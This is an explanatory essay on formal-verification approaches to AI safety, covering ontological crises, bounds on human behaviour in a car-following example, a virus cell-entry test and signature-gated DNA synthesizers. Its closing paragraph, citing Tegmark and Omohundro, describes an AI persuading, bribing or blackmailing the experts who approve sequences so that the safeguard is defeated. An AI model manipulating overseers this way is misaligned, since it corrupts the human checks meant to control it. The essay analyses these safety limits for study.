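When engineers adopt a more accurate or more detailed model, they need to translate specifications written for the old one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem for AI systems that revise their own models of the world. Suppose a system trained on classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

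de Blanc tested a solution on a corridor. An agent believes that the corridor has four places in a row, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A program searches for translations between the two models that let each one predict the other as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the right-hand end of the new corridor matched the right-hand end of the old one, so the goal survived. The middle place of the five matched the second and third of the original four with almost equal probability.

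A safety specification might not translate as well. Suppose the third of the four places was forbidden because of a hole in the floor. Under de Blanc's translation, the fourth of the five places is forbidden and the middle one is about half forbidden. The verifier needs a definite answer on whether the middle place is forbidden, but neither model contains one. Someone has to remember why the original place was forbidden and check where the hole is.

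de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. Temperature is an easier case than the example suggests, because physicists kept their thermometers when they adopted quantum mechanics, and the new theory explained the readings. Nobody has a comparable instrument for life or personhood. Before ventilators, a person's heart soon stopped once the brain did, so doctors rarely had to choose between the two as a definition of death. The new machines forced them to choose.

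### A driver who may brake or swerve

People also appear in a world model as causes of what happens. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to interpret. They would therefore treat people as nondeterministic and list what each person might do, so the value of the proof would depend on how long the list is.

For example, a self-driving car might be following a human-driven car, with both travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The self-driving car takes half a second to react, and both cars can brake at up to 8 metres per second every second.

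| What the human drivers may do | Gap needed to rule out a collision | What a verifier can prove for a gap of 20 metres |
|---|---|---|
| The driver ahead brakes gently, at up to 3 metres per second every second | 0.6 metres | No collision |
| The driver ahead brakes as hard as possible | 15 metres | No collision |
| The car ahead stops dead, for example by hitting a wall | 71 metres | A collision at no more than 29 metres per second |
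| A driver in the next lane may also swerve at any moment | No gap is enough | Nothing useful |

If both cars brake fully, each needs 56 metres to stop, and the self-driving car travels another 15 metres before it reacts. If the car ahead stops instantly, the self-driving car needs a gap of the full 71 metres. A driver alongside can swerve into the self-driving car no matter what gap it keeps, and could hit it even if it were parked. The verifier must therefore reject every plan, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

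Engineers can remove the swerve from the list, but they then need evidence about how drivers behave, because the physics that limits tyre grip doesn't determine how often people change lanes without looking. They could instead require only that the self-driving car never *causes* a collision. That specification needs a definition of "cause" and a view of what people may reasonably expect of other drivers.

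### A sound model of human psychology

Someone who talks to an AI might do almost anything afterwards, whereas a driver can do little more than steer, accelerate and brake. In the discussion of Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology.

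A safety proof could soundly model a person as able to do anything the human body can do. Under that model, someone might respond to a recipe by burning down the kitchen, so the verifier would have to forbid recipes. Ruling out any of these actions would require a proof that no message the AI could send would lead a person to take them, and no known theory of psychology supports such a proof.

Crowds can be easier to model than individuals. Suppose that each of a million households has a 1 per cent chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment, independently of the others. About 10,000 kettles will be on, and the chance of more than 11,000 is below 10⁻²⁰. A power company could rely on that figure only while the households act independently, which they would stop doing if an AI sent them all a message that made them boil water at once. Ammann accepts that the approach is less suited to problems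 where individual actions don't average out.

She also describes a way to avoid modelling psychology by restricting what the AI can tell people. The AI would have to prove that its answer to a problem is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If a thousand answers were acceptable, its choice among them could convey about ten bits, and Ammann would accept a limited amount of such freedom. The restrictions could work for finding the cheapest railway timetable, given a fixed rule for breaking ties, but they would make conversation impossible. The critic wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work would remain possible. This matters because companies that can't work within the restrictions will be tempted to use AI without them.

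### Whether a virus can enter a cell

Ammann proposes testing whether any of a virus's proteins could let it into a human cell, a narrower question that replaces the question of harm.

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| List the proteins that the virus's genes code for | Biology, mainly the genetic code |
| List the proteins on the surfaces of human cells | Biology, from observations of many tissues and people |
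| Work out whether each pair could let the virus in | Physics in principle, with fitted approximations in practice |
| Reject every virus that could get in | A deliberate overapproximation |
| Accept every virus that could not | A decision about which harms to cover |

The physical step involves a much smaller calculation than simulating a human body. The patch of membrane that Ammann wants to model, with its surroundings, contains a few hundred million atoms. A virus with ten proteins, checked against the about 3,000 kinds of protein on human cells, gives 30,000 pairs. The calculations would still need proven margins of error, which physicists can't yet provide even for melting ice.

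The lists could also be incomplete. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the surface of cells, so a model that included the proteins but omitted their sugars could wrongly classify influenza as harmless. Hatfield-Dodds objects that biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Ammann's test doesn't require all of that knowledge, but it does require a complete list of the ways into a cell.

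Rejecting every virus that can enter a cell is cautious, because many would do no harm inside it, including the modified viruses that doctors use in gene therapies.

The test would pass some viruses that can harm people without entering human cells. For example, the bacterium that causes diphtheria makes its toxin only if it carries a gene that a virus brought into it. That virus would pass because it infects bacteria, not human cells. A virus that destroys wheat would also pass. A virus that passes might also mutate later into one that can enter human cells. Ammann presents the test as part of a larger system, which would stockpile antibodies against threatening proteins, refuse to make sequences that no antibody could counter, and monitor the environment for outbreaks. She says this is beyond current capabilities.

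### A list that people approve

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that biochemical design software would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Critics could reasonably take this to mean a proof about human biology. In Omohundro's later plan, the proof shows only that the synthesizer follows an expert-approved list.

An approving body could add a digital signature to each sequence it accepts. The specification for the synthesizer would then be

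make(s) → signed(s)

which means that the machine makes sequence s only if s has a valid signature. Nothing in this formula refers to people or harm. A verifier can check the software against it, and the hardware needs protection only against tampering, which is difficult enough.

Dickson pointed out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that today's DNA synthesizers come with no formal guarantee that they can't make smallpox. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences is easy to evade if the machine checks only for exact matches. The smallpox genome has about 186,000 letters, and each can be changed to three others, so more than 550,000 versions differ from it by one letter. A machine restricted to a list of approved sequences would make none of these versions unless somebody had signed one.

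The approving body still has to consider what people might do with the DNA afterwards. A laboratory could order short, harmless pieces and join them into something dangerous, even if the synthesizer made only what was on its list. The plan also leaves the experts to decide what counts as harm, and Tegmark and Omohundro warn that AI may be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people. If an AI did this to the experts, their signatures would still be valid, and the synthesizer would make whatever they had signed.
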